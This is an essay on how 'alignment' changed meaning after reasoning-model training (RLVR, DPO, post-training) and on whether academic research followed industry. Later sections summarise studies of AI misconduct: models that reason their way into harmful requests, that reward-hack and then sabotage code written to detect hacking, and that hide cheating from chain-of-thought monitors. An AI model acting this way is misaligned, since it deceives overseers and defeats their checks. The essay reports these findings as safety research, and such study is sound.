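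The team, from Harvard and Google DeepMind, gave language models the same choices and fitted a model from psychology to estimate how much weight each language model put on informing the listener, being kind and appearing to balance the two. Companies' reasoning models put more weight on informing than on being kind. The team also trained Qwen and Llama models on each of two preference datasets, using either DPO or PPO, for a total of eight combinations. Most of the change in the models' priorities happened in the first quarter of preference training. The choice of base model seemed to matter more than the dataset or the algorithm, but the team tested only two base models, so this result may not generalize.

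## What happened to the word "alignment" and to safety questions?

In July 2024, *A Comprehensive Survey of LLM Alignment Techniques* (Wang, Bi et al., 2024) reviewed RLHF, DPO and related methods. The current version has a new title, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, and now covers verifiable rewards first, in about 35 pages. RLHF and every form of DPO share about 18. The team works mainly at Salesforce, so this is not an example of academics changing their vocabulary. It is still unusually clear evidence of a change in vocabulary, because the same people renamed the same survey after its subject had grown.

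More generally, the word "alignment" may have narrowed to preferences and safety, no longer covering reasoning. It may instead have spread to new uses, or writers may have dropped it where it had only meant tuning a model.

### Alignment beside reasoning

*Towards Large Reasoning Models*, a survey from January 2025, shows the vocabulary in use when R1 appeared. Although its subject is reasoning, it names RLHF and a version of it that uses AI judges as the two dominant reinforcement learning methods for language models. It describes DPO and its variants as ways to align models with human preferences.

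Later that year, *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) classified alignment and RLVR as separate branches of the field. Nine of the ten researchers have university affiliations, and two are at ByteDance. The paper labels several earlier surveys "Alignment only" and counts this as a gap in their coverage. In 2024, a survey of alignment methods could be taken as a survey of reinforcement learning for language models, but by late 2025 it covered only one part of the field.

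*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same division, with one heading for alignment through human preferences and another for improving capabilities through verifiable rewards. *Latent-Space Contrastive Reinforcement Learning for Stable and Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2026) goes further, describing research attention moving from "surface-level alignment toward deeper reasoning." The term "surface-level" makes sense only if alignment means making answers more agreeable, and not in the broad sense that includes keeping control of systems more capable than their overseers.

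These works support the first account, but they do not show that R1 narrowed the word's meaning. Many DPO papers had already used "alignment" for preference tuning alone. But reasoning now had its own name and methods, so writers could contrast it with alignment.

### Verifiable rewards as alignment

Other papers extended the term "alignment" to cover RLVR. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) treats both DPO and RLVR as forms of alignment that go beyond supervised fine-tuning. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory, puts the debate over whether RLVR creates new reasoning abilities under the heading "Reinforcement Learning for Alignment." The title of *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) contains the phrase "Verifiable-Reward Alignment."

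*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives a reason for this usage. It defines alignment methods by a shared objective, which is to maximize reward minus a penalty for drifting from a reference model. The methods differ only in where the reward comes from and how the optimizer works. Training on school arithmetic therefore counts as alignment, as in the paper's example of nanochat, a small training project that applies RLVR to GSM8K problems.

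The definition is mathematically tidy, but it classifies some training runs oddly. DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero dropped the penalty for drifting from the reference model, so by a strict reading they would not be alignment, while nearly identical runs with a small penalty would be. The definition also omits any reference to what people value or intend.

The survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* contains both usages of "alignment". It says RLVR "redefines alignment" for tasks with verifiable outcomes, but also describes another survey's scheme that treats alignment and reasoning as two of five separate kinds of post-training. The first usage is defensible for a mathematics problem, where the user wants the right answer and a verifier rewards it. It is of little help with requests where people disagree, or where a model could pass the check without doing what the user wanted.

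### "Post-training" as the common label

Lambert tried to keep "alignment" in the name of a family of methods by calling DPO and its variants "Direct Alignment Algorithms." Gorbatovski and colleagues used the name in the title of their 2025 comparison of preference losses, but most people kept saying DPO, and Lambert concedes in his lecture on DPO that the name "didn't stick much."

The term "post-training" did better than "alignment." Lambert describes his course as being about "RLHF and post-training," and the subtitle of his book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, pairs the same two terms. The label is practical because it describes when the training happens, not what it is for. Tülu 3's recipe, for example, includes supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLVR, and "alignment" doesn't obviously cover training a model to solve equations. Lambert also points out that reasoning models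 still use large amounts of RLHF, so "reasoning training" would be just as misleading a name for the whole recipe.

This supports the third account. Where "alignment" had meant only a stage of training, "post-training" could replace it with no loss of meaning, and without suggesting, as "alignment" had, that the work addressed safety.

### Pluralistic, bidirectional and edge alignment

Researchers who still wanted to study what models should value often added an adjective to the word "alignment". *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) called for AI systems that work for people with different values and defined three ways a model could be pluralistic. If someone asks whether it is wrong to eat meat, a model with Overton pluralism presents the range of reasonable answers. A steerable model answers from a particular point of view when asked to. A model with distributional pluralism gives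 each answer about as often as people in a chosen population do.

The roadmap appeared in February 2024, before o1 and R1, as did much of the work on bidirectional alignment, which studies how people and AI adapt to each other. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Knearem and colleagues, June 2024) set out that idea in a review of more than 400 papers. The shift to verifiable rewards therefore cannot have started the spread of the word "alignment" to new uses, which was already under way while preference optimization was at its height.

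Later work combined pluralism and RLVR. *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) compares several ways to train a model to answer from a given point of view. One of its datasets, OpinionQA, comes from opinion surveys. The recorded responses can serve as the answer key, even though there is no correct opinion.

RLVR outperformed supervised fine-tuning, including fine-tuning on human-written reasoning. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it needed only 10–20% of the training examples to match the other methods on a dataset of value judgments, and 25–30% on OpinionQA. So a group could adopt the new method and still study questions about values. The result applies only to predicting recorded judgments, which is different from deciding how a model should treat people who disagree.

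By October 2026, pluralistic alignment had become a large enough topic to need its own survey, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026). Its search terms pair "pluralistic alignment" with DPO, personas and values, but not with GRPO or RLVR, so the searches were better suited to finding preference methods. The survey also used citation tracking, which could still have turned up papers that used verifiable rewards.

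An older line of research studies how to give machines human values, independent of any particular method for training language models. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) reviews this literature. Its search and citation tracing found 172 papers, of which 85 met the criteria for full analysis. Some of the papers propose techniques, while others argue about how to think about the problem.

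In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) use "general alignment" for RLHF, DPO and similar methods that reduce preferences to a single score. They contrast it with "edge alignment," for cases where goals conflict, people legitimately disagree or the model lacks information it needs. For example, if someone asks for code to find security weaknesses, a good response may be to ask what authorization they have. The researchers gave four models 91 invented prompts of this kind and judged that only 13.7% of the responses handled the difficulty properly. They present this as a demonstration, not a benchmark, and argue that average scores for helpfulness and safety can hide such failures.

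All three accounts therefore have some support, but they apply to different groups of writers. Writers on reasoning tended to use "alignment" only for preferences, people describing complete training recipes switched to "post-training," and researchers interested in values added adjectives to "alignment." The spread of "alignment" to RLVR goes against all three tendencies. These texts were found because they use the relevant words, so they show which meanings were in use but not how common each was.

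### Two attempts to count the literature

Bao and colleagues also counted papers on Google Scholar from 2022 to January 2025. They sorted the papers into four groups by searching for sets of phrases, always together with "LLM" or "large language model."

| Group | Examples of search phrases |
|---|---|
| General alignment | RLHF, instruction tuning, Direct Preference Optimization, reward modeling, Constitutional AI |
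| Structural alignment | Pareto optimal, constrained optimization, safety constraint, alignment tax |
| Legitimacy | Pluralistic alignment, social choice, value disagreement, moral uncertainty |
| Interactional alignment | Clarification questions, ambiguity resolution, risk-sensitive alignment |

The four groups were fairly balanced in 2022, when structural alignment made up 32.9% of the total. By 2025, general alignment made up 82.9%. The number of papers in each of the other three groups also rose roughly three- to fourfold, so their falling share does not mean people abandoned those topics.

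The count is a useful record of the surge in preference work, but its data stop in January 2025, the month DeepSeek released R1. The searches also look for methods rather than the word "alignment," and some of the phrases are so broad that a paper on scheduling deliveries with a language model could match "constrained optimization." Google Scholar often searches the full text of papers, so a paper on GRPO that mentioned RLHF only as background could match the first group. Running the same searches through 2026 might therefore show "general alignment" still growing even if few people were working on it.

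Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, asked whether AI safety research deals with harm to Black communities. They had a language model classify 69,290 papers accepted at ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 from their titles and abstracts, after dropping 54 without a usable abstract. They chose this over a keyword search partly because "alignment" can also mean lining up two images. A paper counted as safety research only if it was about problems such as misalignment, misuse or loss of control in highly capable systems, and if that concern was at least as important as the paper's other goals.

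| Year | Safety papers | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

Safety papers more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, while the total number of papers grew by about 39%. This counts against the idea that academic interest in safety collapsed when reasoning became popular. But most of the papers in the 2025 data were submitted before R1's release or within weeks of it, a problem that also affects Khanbayov and Kurban's conference counts. The 2026 conferences would be the strongest test, but Silva and Oduro left them out because some proceedings had not yet appeared.

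Only 398 of the 2,182 safety papers from all six years were mainly about alignment training, while PIRA Blog classified 503 papers from ICLR 2026 alone under alignment, RLHF and preference optimization. The two counts cover different years and use different rules, so their ratio means little, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many papers on "alignment" in the narrow sense did not present safety as a main goal. Even among the 398, only 17% had abstracts that mentioned harm to people or social groups.

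Silva and Oduro found few papers on the problems that motivated Leike and colleagues in 2018. They assigned 113 papers to scalable oversight (how people can supervise systems that are difficult for them to evaluate), 14 to scheming and deception, and two to control. The largest topic was interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, with 761 papers. Agent foundations, a theoretical field, had about six papers in 2020 and eight in 2025, but its share of safety papers fell from 17.6% to 0.6% because the number of other safety papers grew much faster.

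The totals depend heavily on what counts as safety. Silva and Oduro compared their labels with those in *Mind the Gap!*, a study by Roytburg and Miller that also counted work on robustness and verification as safety. Of 1,882 papers labeled as safety in that study, Silva and Oduro gave only 27% the same label in their first screening and classified most of the others as reliability or general machine learning.

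The study's second step, which removed papers where safety was only a side note, was its least certain. A second language model agreed with the first on 85% of papers, but that is only moderately more often than chance would predict. One author reviewed 34 disagreements and sided with the original label in 29. The study also leaves out workshops, journals, preprints and company reports, where much safety research appears.

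### Do ordinary RLVR papers measure safety?

A paper that uses GRPO to improve mathematics scores would probably fall outside Silva and Oduro's safety category, so their count cannot show how often such papers test for safety. *PerMix-RLVR* offers a researcher's impression that work on RLVR has focused mainly on average task performance and on learning from fewer samples, with little attention to whether a model still performs well when its instructions change.

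The three replications from March 2025 (DAPO, Open-Reasoner-Zero and SimpleRL-Zoo) fit that description. They based their main claims on tests such as AIME, MATH and GPQA Diamond, which don't measure whether a model refuses dangerous requests or misleads its users. Three papers picked for prominence cannot establish how common this is among GRPO papers. That would require reading the full evaluations in a random sample of them.

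The omission arose partly because the teams reproduced R1-Zero's reasoning stage, while DeepSeek dealt with safety only in the final stage of R1. Researchers who skip safety tests cannot know whether the method has side effects, though such tests may seem unnecessary for a mathematics experiment on a small base model because it is not a product.

Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, found that RLVR can make a model less likely to give its answer in the requested format, a side effect that may not show up in a mathematics score. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K with answers in a box, then asked it to mark its answers with hash signs instead. Before training, 95.45% of its responses contained the answer in the requested form. In four of five training runs, that rate fell by 35 to 74 percentage points,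 and in the fifth it rose by 2.5 points.

The model had learned a habit that overrode the user's request. A wrongly formatted answer is not dangerous, so this does not measure safety. But Ouyang and colleagues had counted following instructions as alignment in 2022, and by that standard RLVR made the model less aligned in most runs while improving its mathematics. Chang and colleagues also found that scoring that depended on a particular format exaggerated the gains in correctness.

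Researchers had begun to discuss such effects as a general problem by September 2025, when Tu, Wu and colleagues published the position paper *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Nearly all of the group were at universities, including Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Tokyo.

### The safety cost of reasoning training

University researchers also tested safety directly. In *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025), Zheng-Xin Yong and Stephen Bach of Brown University studied models after harmless training in mathematics or programming. Several of these models reasoned their way into answering harmful requests. When asked for a plan to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, for example, a model might reason that the user could be a security professional testing the shop's defences, although nothing in the request suggested this. The models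 often recognized that a request was harmful and answered it anyway. Yong and Bach found that adding a small amount of reasoning about safety to the training data prevented most of this loss of safety.

*STAR-1* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2025), from a team led at the University of California, Santa Cruz, tested a similar remedy by fine-tuning reasoning models on 1,000 carefully selected examples in which a model considers safety rules before it answers. Safety scores improved by 40% on average across four benchmarks, while reasoning scores fell by only 1.1% on average across five tasks. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), from the Georgia Institute of Technology, however, found that safety training restored refusals in reasoning models but noticeably weakened their reasoning. How much reasoning ability a model loses therefore seems to depend on the training examples, and data that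 shows it how to reason about a request may do less harm than data that teaches it to refuse at once.

These studies are weaker evidence about RLVR than about reasoning training in general, because many of the open reasoning models they tested, including the distilled versions of R1, learned by imitating another model's solutions. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025), Cho, Song and colleagues tested RLVR itself and found that it could improve reasoning while maintaining or even strengthening a model's safeguards on five benchmarks of harmful or adversarial requests.

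They also derived limits on how much safety can deteriorate when a penalty keeps the model close to its starting point. This is reasonable, since a model that changes little is less likely to lose its earlier behavior. But DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero removed that penalty, so the limits do not apply to them. A base model that has never learned to refuse also has no safeguards to preserve.

### Reward hacking as a safety question

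*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* presents the absence of reward-model error as RLVR's main advantage over RLHF. It describes only one remaining failure, that a model may exploit a weak check. Most RLVR papers treat this as a data-quality problem.

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, reported a more serious consequence. The researchers began with a pretrained model and gave it information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, for example by adding documents describing them to its training data. One trick was to make a program exit early with a code that signalled success, so that the tests appeared to have passed. The researchers then trained the model with reinforcement learning on real programming tasks that Anthropic had used before and knew to be vulnerable to cheating.

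The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When asked to help write code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When asked a simple question about its goals, it reasoned in half of its responses about hiding its real aims. The researchers' explanation is that the model had learned from its pretraining text to associate cheating with other bad behaviour, so reinforcing cheating made the other behaviour more likely.

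After ordinary RLHF safety training on chat-like prompts, the model behaved well in conversations and looked aligned on tests that resembled them, but it still misbehaved on longer tasks with tools. More varied safety training worked better, as did preventing the cheating. Telling the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable in this setting also helped. It still cheated, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared, presumably because cheating no longer implied that the model was acting badly.

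The experiment shows that a faulty verifier can cause harm beyond the task it checks. It does not show how often this happens in practice, because the researchers gave the model knowledge of the tricks and chose tasks where those tricks would work. Anthropic did not consider the resulting models dangerous. The academic studies of noisy verifiers discussed earlier mostly measured lost accuracy. A mathematics checker that wrongly rejects correct answers also gives a model less opportunity to cheat deliberately than a programming environment it can manipulate. Still, university groups that train open models on code could test for the same effect just by adding some questions about the model's wider behaviour to their evaluations.

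### Reading a model's reasoning

Reasoning models also gave safety researchers something new to inspect, the steps a model writes out before it acts. In chain-of-thought monitoring, a person or a second model reads these steps for signs of cheating. This works only if the text reflects what drives the model's behaviour.

OpenAI tested the idea in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025). A weaker model read the reasoning of a stronger one during training on programming tasks, and it caught much cheating that was harder to detect from the actions alone. The stronger model sometimes wrote that it planned to get around the tests. When the researchers penalized such thoughts, the model, with enough training, kept cheating but stopped writing about it. They therefore advised developers not to put strong pressure on the reasoning, even if this means leaving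 unpleasant thoughts in place.

Some of the preference work described earlier conflicts with that advice. DeepSeek applied its safety reward to R1's reasoning as well as its answers, and researchers at Nankai University rewarded reasoning that satisfied a checklist. Neither team set out to hide anything, and mild or brief pressure may do little harm. But both gave the model an incentive to write reasoning that a judge would rate highly.

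Models can also leave things out of their reasoning without any such pressure. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions and identified the cases where a model used them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of those cases on average, and R1 in 39%. A monitor that relied on the written reasoning would have missed most of these cases. The models disclosed the hints less often on questions from GPQA than on those from MMLU, an easier, broad test of knowledge.

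In July 2025, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from companies, universities, nonprofits and the UK government called monitoring a model's reasoning promising but fragile in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. They asked developers to measure whether changes in training made reasoning harder to monitor. That December, OpenAI published such measurements in *Monitoring Monitorability*, using 13 evaluations in 24 environments. Reading the reasoning was generally more informative than watching only actions and answers. Longer reasoning was easier to monitor, and reinforcement learning at the scale tested had not made reasoning much harder to monitor. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought*, from March 2026, reported that models usually failed when instructed to write their reasoning in a particular way, although they could follow similar instructions in their answers. This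 suggests that they would also struggle to hide their reasoning on purpose.

Chain-of-thought monitoring was still useful in early 2026, but it depended on how developers trained their models. Much of the evidence came from the developers themselves. University researchers could study the full reasoning of R1 and other open models, but OpenAI showed outsiders only summaries of its models' reasoning, so researchers could not repeat the company's tests on those models without its help.

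## Does the shift show that the earlier surge followed industry?

One could conclude from the shift after R1 that most academics had never been very concerned with alignment in the broad sense, and had taken up preferences because the leading companies had. The argument runs as follows:

1. Researchers left preference work when the leading companies turned to reasoning.
2. Researchers who had taken up preferences out of concern about alignment would have stayed.
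3. The earlier surge therefore followed the companies, not concern about alignment.

The argument also depends on two unstated assumptions. The first is that mostly the same people, with the same motives, wrote the papers of both periods. The second is that industry and concern are the only possible explanations, so that ruling out concern leaves industry.

### Did the same people leave?

The evidence that researchers left is incomplete, because preference work could have lost share without losing anyone, and the individual cases point both ways.

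Newcomers to language-model training could explain much of the change. Khanbayov and Kurban found that reinforcement learning was the most common topic at both ICLR and NeurIPS over 2017 to 2025 as a whole, so many people had the skills to take up GRPO without having worked on preferences. If they and new doctoral students wrote most of the additional papers, the shift shows what attracted people in 2025 but tells us very little about what had attracted other people two years earlier.

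It is plausible that many of those who wrote preference papers in 2023 were newcomers too, and that newcomers tend to go wherever the frontier is. But this argument rests on an analogy between two groups, and records of the same people changing course would be much better evidence.

### Would a concerned researcher have stayed?

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that researchers worried about alignment would have kept working on preference tuning. Christiano saw RLHF as a first step towards harder alignment problems. By that reasoning, these researchers should have moved on once preference tuning worked reasonably well, rather than publish another variant of the DPO loss in 2025.

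Researchers can also change topics as new opportunities arise while keeping the same motives. Reasoning models gave safety researchers new problems, such as whether a model's written reasoning can be trusted. If a study counted only preference papers, a researcher who moved from DPO to these problems would appear to have abandoned alignment. Concern about safety can even be a reason to study whichever method produces the most capable systems, since those may also be the most dangerous.

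Verifiable rewards may also have appealed to people who distrusted reward models, because a reward based on the known answer to a mathematics problem is harder to exploit than one based on a model's prediction of what people like.

This appeal has limits. Alignment in the broad sense is hardest where people cannot easily check a system's work, and a verifier does not help there. Someone who chose RLVR for safety reasons would probably also have looked for reward hacking, or tested how the trained model behaved outside mathematics. But the best-known replications of March 2025 based their main claims on reasoning scores. Safety may well have motivated some individuals, but it does not explain those papers well.

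Following industry is also harder to separate from concern about alignment than the argument requires. Industry's interest in RLHF came partly from its own safety researchers, so a student who copied InstructGPT in 2023 was following a company and also taking up what that company's researchers considered alignment work. The student may not have shared their reasons, since people often adopt a tool without its original purpose. But even if academics followed industry, concern about alignment may still have influenced them.

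### Four explanations and their predictions

The argument also leaves out the possibility that researchers took up whatever methods they had the resources to run and could publish, regardless of where those methods came from or what they were for. Different researchers may also have had different motives.

| Explanation | Timing | People | Stated aims | Measured outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry-led | Surges follow companies' results, even when the method is secret or expensive | People with company ties or hopes of a company job move early | Matching or explaining companies' models | The benchmarks that companies report |
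| Concern-led | Surges follow new risks or new safety methods | Most people stay or move to other safety problems | Safety, honesty, human oversight | Harm, deception and control as well as helpfulness |
| Feasibility-led | Surges follow cheap methods, open data and working code | Groups move when a method fits their hardware | Simpler, cheaper or more stable training | Whatever is quick to score automatically |
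| Mixed | Several overlapping waves | Some leave, some stay, and newcomers differ from both | Different aims in different papers | Mostly convenient benchmarks, with a minority testing for harm |

A mixed population of researchers is the most realistic explanation, but it is also the hardest to refute because some mixture would fit almost any result. It becomes informative only when someone estimates how large each group was.

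### An example with invented numbers

To illustrate the reasoning with invented numbers, suppose a shift like the one in 2025 had a probability of 0.9 if industry led the earlier surge, 0.3 if concern led it, and 0.85 if feasibility did.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, multiplies each explanation's starting probability by the corresponding number and rescales the results to add up to 1. If each explanation starts at one third, industry ends at 44%, feasibility at 41% and concern at 15%. The shift counts substantially against concern but barely favours industry over feasibility. Someone who had already ruled out concern and thought the other two equally likely would move only from 50% to 51% in favour of industry.

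The result for concern depends on the 0.3 figure, which is based on the assumption that concerned researchers would usually have stayed. If we raise it to 0.6 because of the objections above, the final probabilities are 38% for industry, 36% for feasibility and 26% for concern. The shift would then be fairly weak evidence even against concern.

The same figures can illustrate a mixed population if each is read as one person's chance of moving. In a hypothetical field of 1,000 preference researchers, 400 follow industry, 300 are concerned about alignment and 300 choose what is feasible. On average, 360, 90 and 255 of them would move, or 705 in total. A field could therefore lose about 70% of its members even if 30% had joined out of concern. The 210 concerned researchers who stayed would make up 71% of those remaining, and a study of the field's original motives that interviewed only those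 who left would miss them.

### The order of events in 2023

Only cases where the two explanations predict different things can show whether academics followed industry or took up methods once they became feasible. The start of the preference surge is a partial example, because companies showed that RLHF worked long before most academics could use it.

Many groups were trying to reproduce RLHF before DPO appeared in May 2023. Lambert calls the DPO paper a breakthrough in accessibility and writes that Zephyr, Tülu 2 and other models from that autumn "opened the floodgates of post-training research."

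This order suggests that companies gave researchers a goal and DPO made it practical to pursue. The surge of papers came only after DPO was working, but it should have started earlier if a company's success had been enough to cause it. DPO's low resource demands also can't easily be the whole explanation, because many groups had already been trying to reproduce a more demanding method. The delay is not decisive, though, because research takes months and ChatGPT had made the value of RLHF obvious only at the end of 2022. Lambert is also recalling events in which he took part.

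Academics may have followed industry in choosing the problem, but they did not simply copy the companies' method, and Meta later adopted theirs. According to Lambert and Timbers, Meta trained Llama 2, released in July 2023, with PPO and rejection sampling, which keeps the best of several answers according to a reward model. For Llama 3, a year later, Meta replaced PPO with DPO, a method from Stanford, within 14 months of its publication.

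### What the preference papers said and measured

The papers contain more direct evidence of motive. In DPO's introduction, Rafailov and colleagues wrote that choosing a model's behaviour is crucial to building systems that are "safe, performant, and controllable." They gave ordinary examples, such as a coding assistant that should understand common programming mistakes but write good code, and a model that should know about a misconception half of people believe but not repeat it in half of its answers.

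These examples concern quality and truthfulness in current systems, not control over superhuman ones. Safety was a general reason to care about the subject, but the rest of the argument for DPO specifically was mostly about feasibility.

Zephyr's developers at Hugging Face called themselves the H4 team, for "Helpful, Honest, Harmless, Huggy", but their paper set harmlessness aside. Tunstall and colleagues explained that they trained Zephyr on the outputs of publicly available models, which made suitable safety data harder to produce, and they called safety an important subject for future work. They gave a practical reason for leaving safety out, so the omission does not show that they were indifferent to it.

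Zephyr's main tests were 160 questions from MT-Bench and 805 from AlpacaEval, which its developers described as mostly focused on helpfulness. They also ran TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, to check that training had not made the model less truthful. None of these tests measured harm. Llama 2's chat model, which Zephyr beat on MT-Bench, had been trained with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. The open recipe reproduced the part of that training that improved chat scores but left out the safety part.

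Zephyr came from Hugging Face, a company, so it is better evidence of the recipe academics adopted than of their motives. Ai2 and the University of Washington used Zephyr's settings for Tülu 2 but did test the model for toxic text. Other university researchers studied users with conflicting preferences or models that could represent different values, which are alignment questions that go beyond chat quality. These examples suggest that different researchers had different motives.

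A paper's measurements are usually better evidence of researchers' motives than the claims in its introduction. Testing for harm takes time and can produce embarrassing results, whereas a sentence about safety is easy to write and may please reviewers. But a researcher who worries about superhuman AI might not mention it in a technical paper, and one with little computing power might skip safety tests.

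A few influential papers also cannot represent the hundreds that followed them. A better study would take a random sample of preference papers from 2023 and 2024, record each paper's aims and impact statement, and check whether its experiments measured harm. It could then ask the researchers why they chose the subject and why some of them left it. Their answers should be treated with some caution, because people who now work on reasoning may misremember how strong their earlier interest in alignment was.

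In his lecture on DPO, Lambert compares the excitement of improving DPO methods in 2024 to that of reinforcement learning in 2025 and tool use in 2026. This is one participant's impression, but if many researchers felt the same way, they were moving towards whatever was advancing quickly. That motive could lead them to follow a breakthrough from a university as readily as one from a company.

### Did academics move again in 2026?

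If academics had followed the leading AI companies twice, we would expect them to do so again when those companies next changed their methods. By 2026, companies were training models as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as search engines. Several companies had also adopted on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes its own answer and a teacher model scores every token.

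The attraction is more detailed feedback. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a post that the AI company published in October 2025, describes a student model that gives the wrong answer "21" to an arithmetic problem. Reinforcement learning tells the model that 21 is wrong, but not whether it got the order of operations wrong or made a slip in the arithmetic. A teacher can point to the place. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, give a common formula for a token's score:

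score = log(teacher's probability / student's probability)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the score is about +1.1, and training makes the token more likely. If the student gave it 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01, the score is about −3.9, and training makes it less likely.

The idea is much older than the companies' methods. Song and Zheng, of Tencent, trace it to DAgger, a 2011 method in which an expert corrects a learner in situations that the learner's own mistakes lead to. MiniLLM and GKD had applied the idea to language models by 2024. As with STaR and verifiable rewards, researchers had the main components well before a company made them widely known.

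Companies then showed that on-policy distillation took little compute. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how Thinking Machines developed its version, notes that Alibaba's Qwen3 report listed 1,800 GPU-hours for on-policy distillation and 17,920 for reinforcement learning. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) adds that distillation also gave better results. Thinking Machines trained a model with reinforcement learning and then distilled the result back into the original base model, which took 7 to 10 times fewer training steps. That saving does not include the compute used to train the teacher.

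The companies that used on-policy distillation to merge specialist models published their recipes between January 2026, when Xiaomi merged about six, and June, when NVIDIA merged more than ten. In *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation*, written at Tsinghua University, Zhang (2026) credits Thinking Machines with popularizing the version that is easiest to fit into reinforcement learning. However, Lambert and Timbers give the growing research literature as one reason companies adopted on-policy distillation, so academia and industry were again influencing each other.

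### Counting the new papers

In *More Methods, Better Agents?*, Zhong, Fang and colleagues (2026) counted preprints on distillation for training agents that first appeared between 25 June and 22 September 2026. Their searches found 635 records, of which they judged 47 to be on topic, or about one every two days. At least 44 of the 47 had appeared by the end of August.

This is a lot of work on a narrow subject soon after several companies had published related recipes. But the count covers only 90 days, so it cannot show whether the rate rose after those recipes came out. The inventory lists each paper's title, date and type of method but not its authors' employers, so it cannot show how many of the papers came from universities. It also does not track researchers across papers, so it cannot show whether they had earlier worked on GRPO or DPO.

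Much agent research involves no training. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of programming agents that improve themselves, lists 25 methods from 2025 and 75 from 2026, through part of the third quarter. Only six of the 75 update the model, compared with eight of the 25 from 2025. The rest change the agent's reusable resources or the software structure around the model. Some people who "moved to agents" may therefore have left post-training altogether. The survey is a curated collection, however, and warns against generalizing from it to the whole field.

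In a collection of widely noticed papers up to April 2026, Du and colleagues classified each topic by how close its share of papers was to its peak. Reinforcement learning and language-model agents were both at or near their peaks, while distillation was growing again after a decline. Agents had not replaced reinforcement learning by then, at least in this collection. The distillation label also covers ordinary ways of training a small model to imitate a large one.

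### How well does 2026 test the explanations?

The order of events is consistent with academia following industry, but almost any new topic in 2026 would fit that pattern. Lambert and Timbers describe six company recipes published between January and June, so any academic surge that began in those months would have come within about two months of one of them. The recipes also differed. Lambert and Timbers' summaries of Kimi K2.5 and MAI-Thinking-1 include no on-policy distillation, so a researcher who wanted to follow industry could have gone in several directions.

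The type of distillation is more informative than the timing. Of the 47 papers that Zhong and colleagues found, 32 used a teacher with information that the student would not have after training, such as a solution or feedback on an earlier attempt. The teacher can then be a copy of the student, which Song and Zheng describe as an option when a stronger model is unavailable or impractical. Most of the papers therefore did not reproduce the companies' practice of merging many specialist models, which few universities could afford to train. This supports the explanation that researchers chose what was feasible, but it does not rule out industry's influence, since people who want to follow companies also have to work with the hardware they have. DPO had similarly been an affordable substitute for RLHF.

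Zhong and colleagues, at Zhejiang University and the company Ant Group, also tested ten of these methods against plain GRPO. They trained Qwen3.5 models of three sizes on four tasks: household chores in a text game, simulated science experiments, question answering with a search tool, and online shopping. Runs averaged about 92 GPU-hours, or half a day on eight H800 chips, which a well-equipped university lab could manage.

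GRPO's average score across the 12 combinations of model and task was 49.7. Only two of the ten alternatives did better, with 54.3 and 51.3, and both took longer to train. Each method had only one training run per combination, so the smaller lead in particular could be chance. The result resembles the earlier comparisons of DPO variants, in which many new losses did no better than the original. Researchers seem to produce variants whenever a method is popular and easy to modify, whether or not the work concerns alignment. The many DPO variants of 2024 are therefore weak evidence that concern about alignment drove the work.

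A sharper test would use a method that companies adopt even though it is harder for universities to run. One candidate, which Zhang mentions, is PPO, which requires the extra value model that GRPO had removed. The developers of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reported that they had gone back from comparing groups of answers to PPO for long agent tasks because they needed to judge individual tokens. If university groups also return to PPO for agents despite needing the extra model, the industry-led explanation would gain support, but if they stay with GRPO and self-distillation on eight chips, feasibility would be the better explanation.
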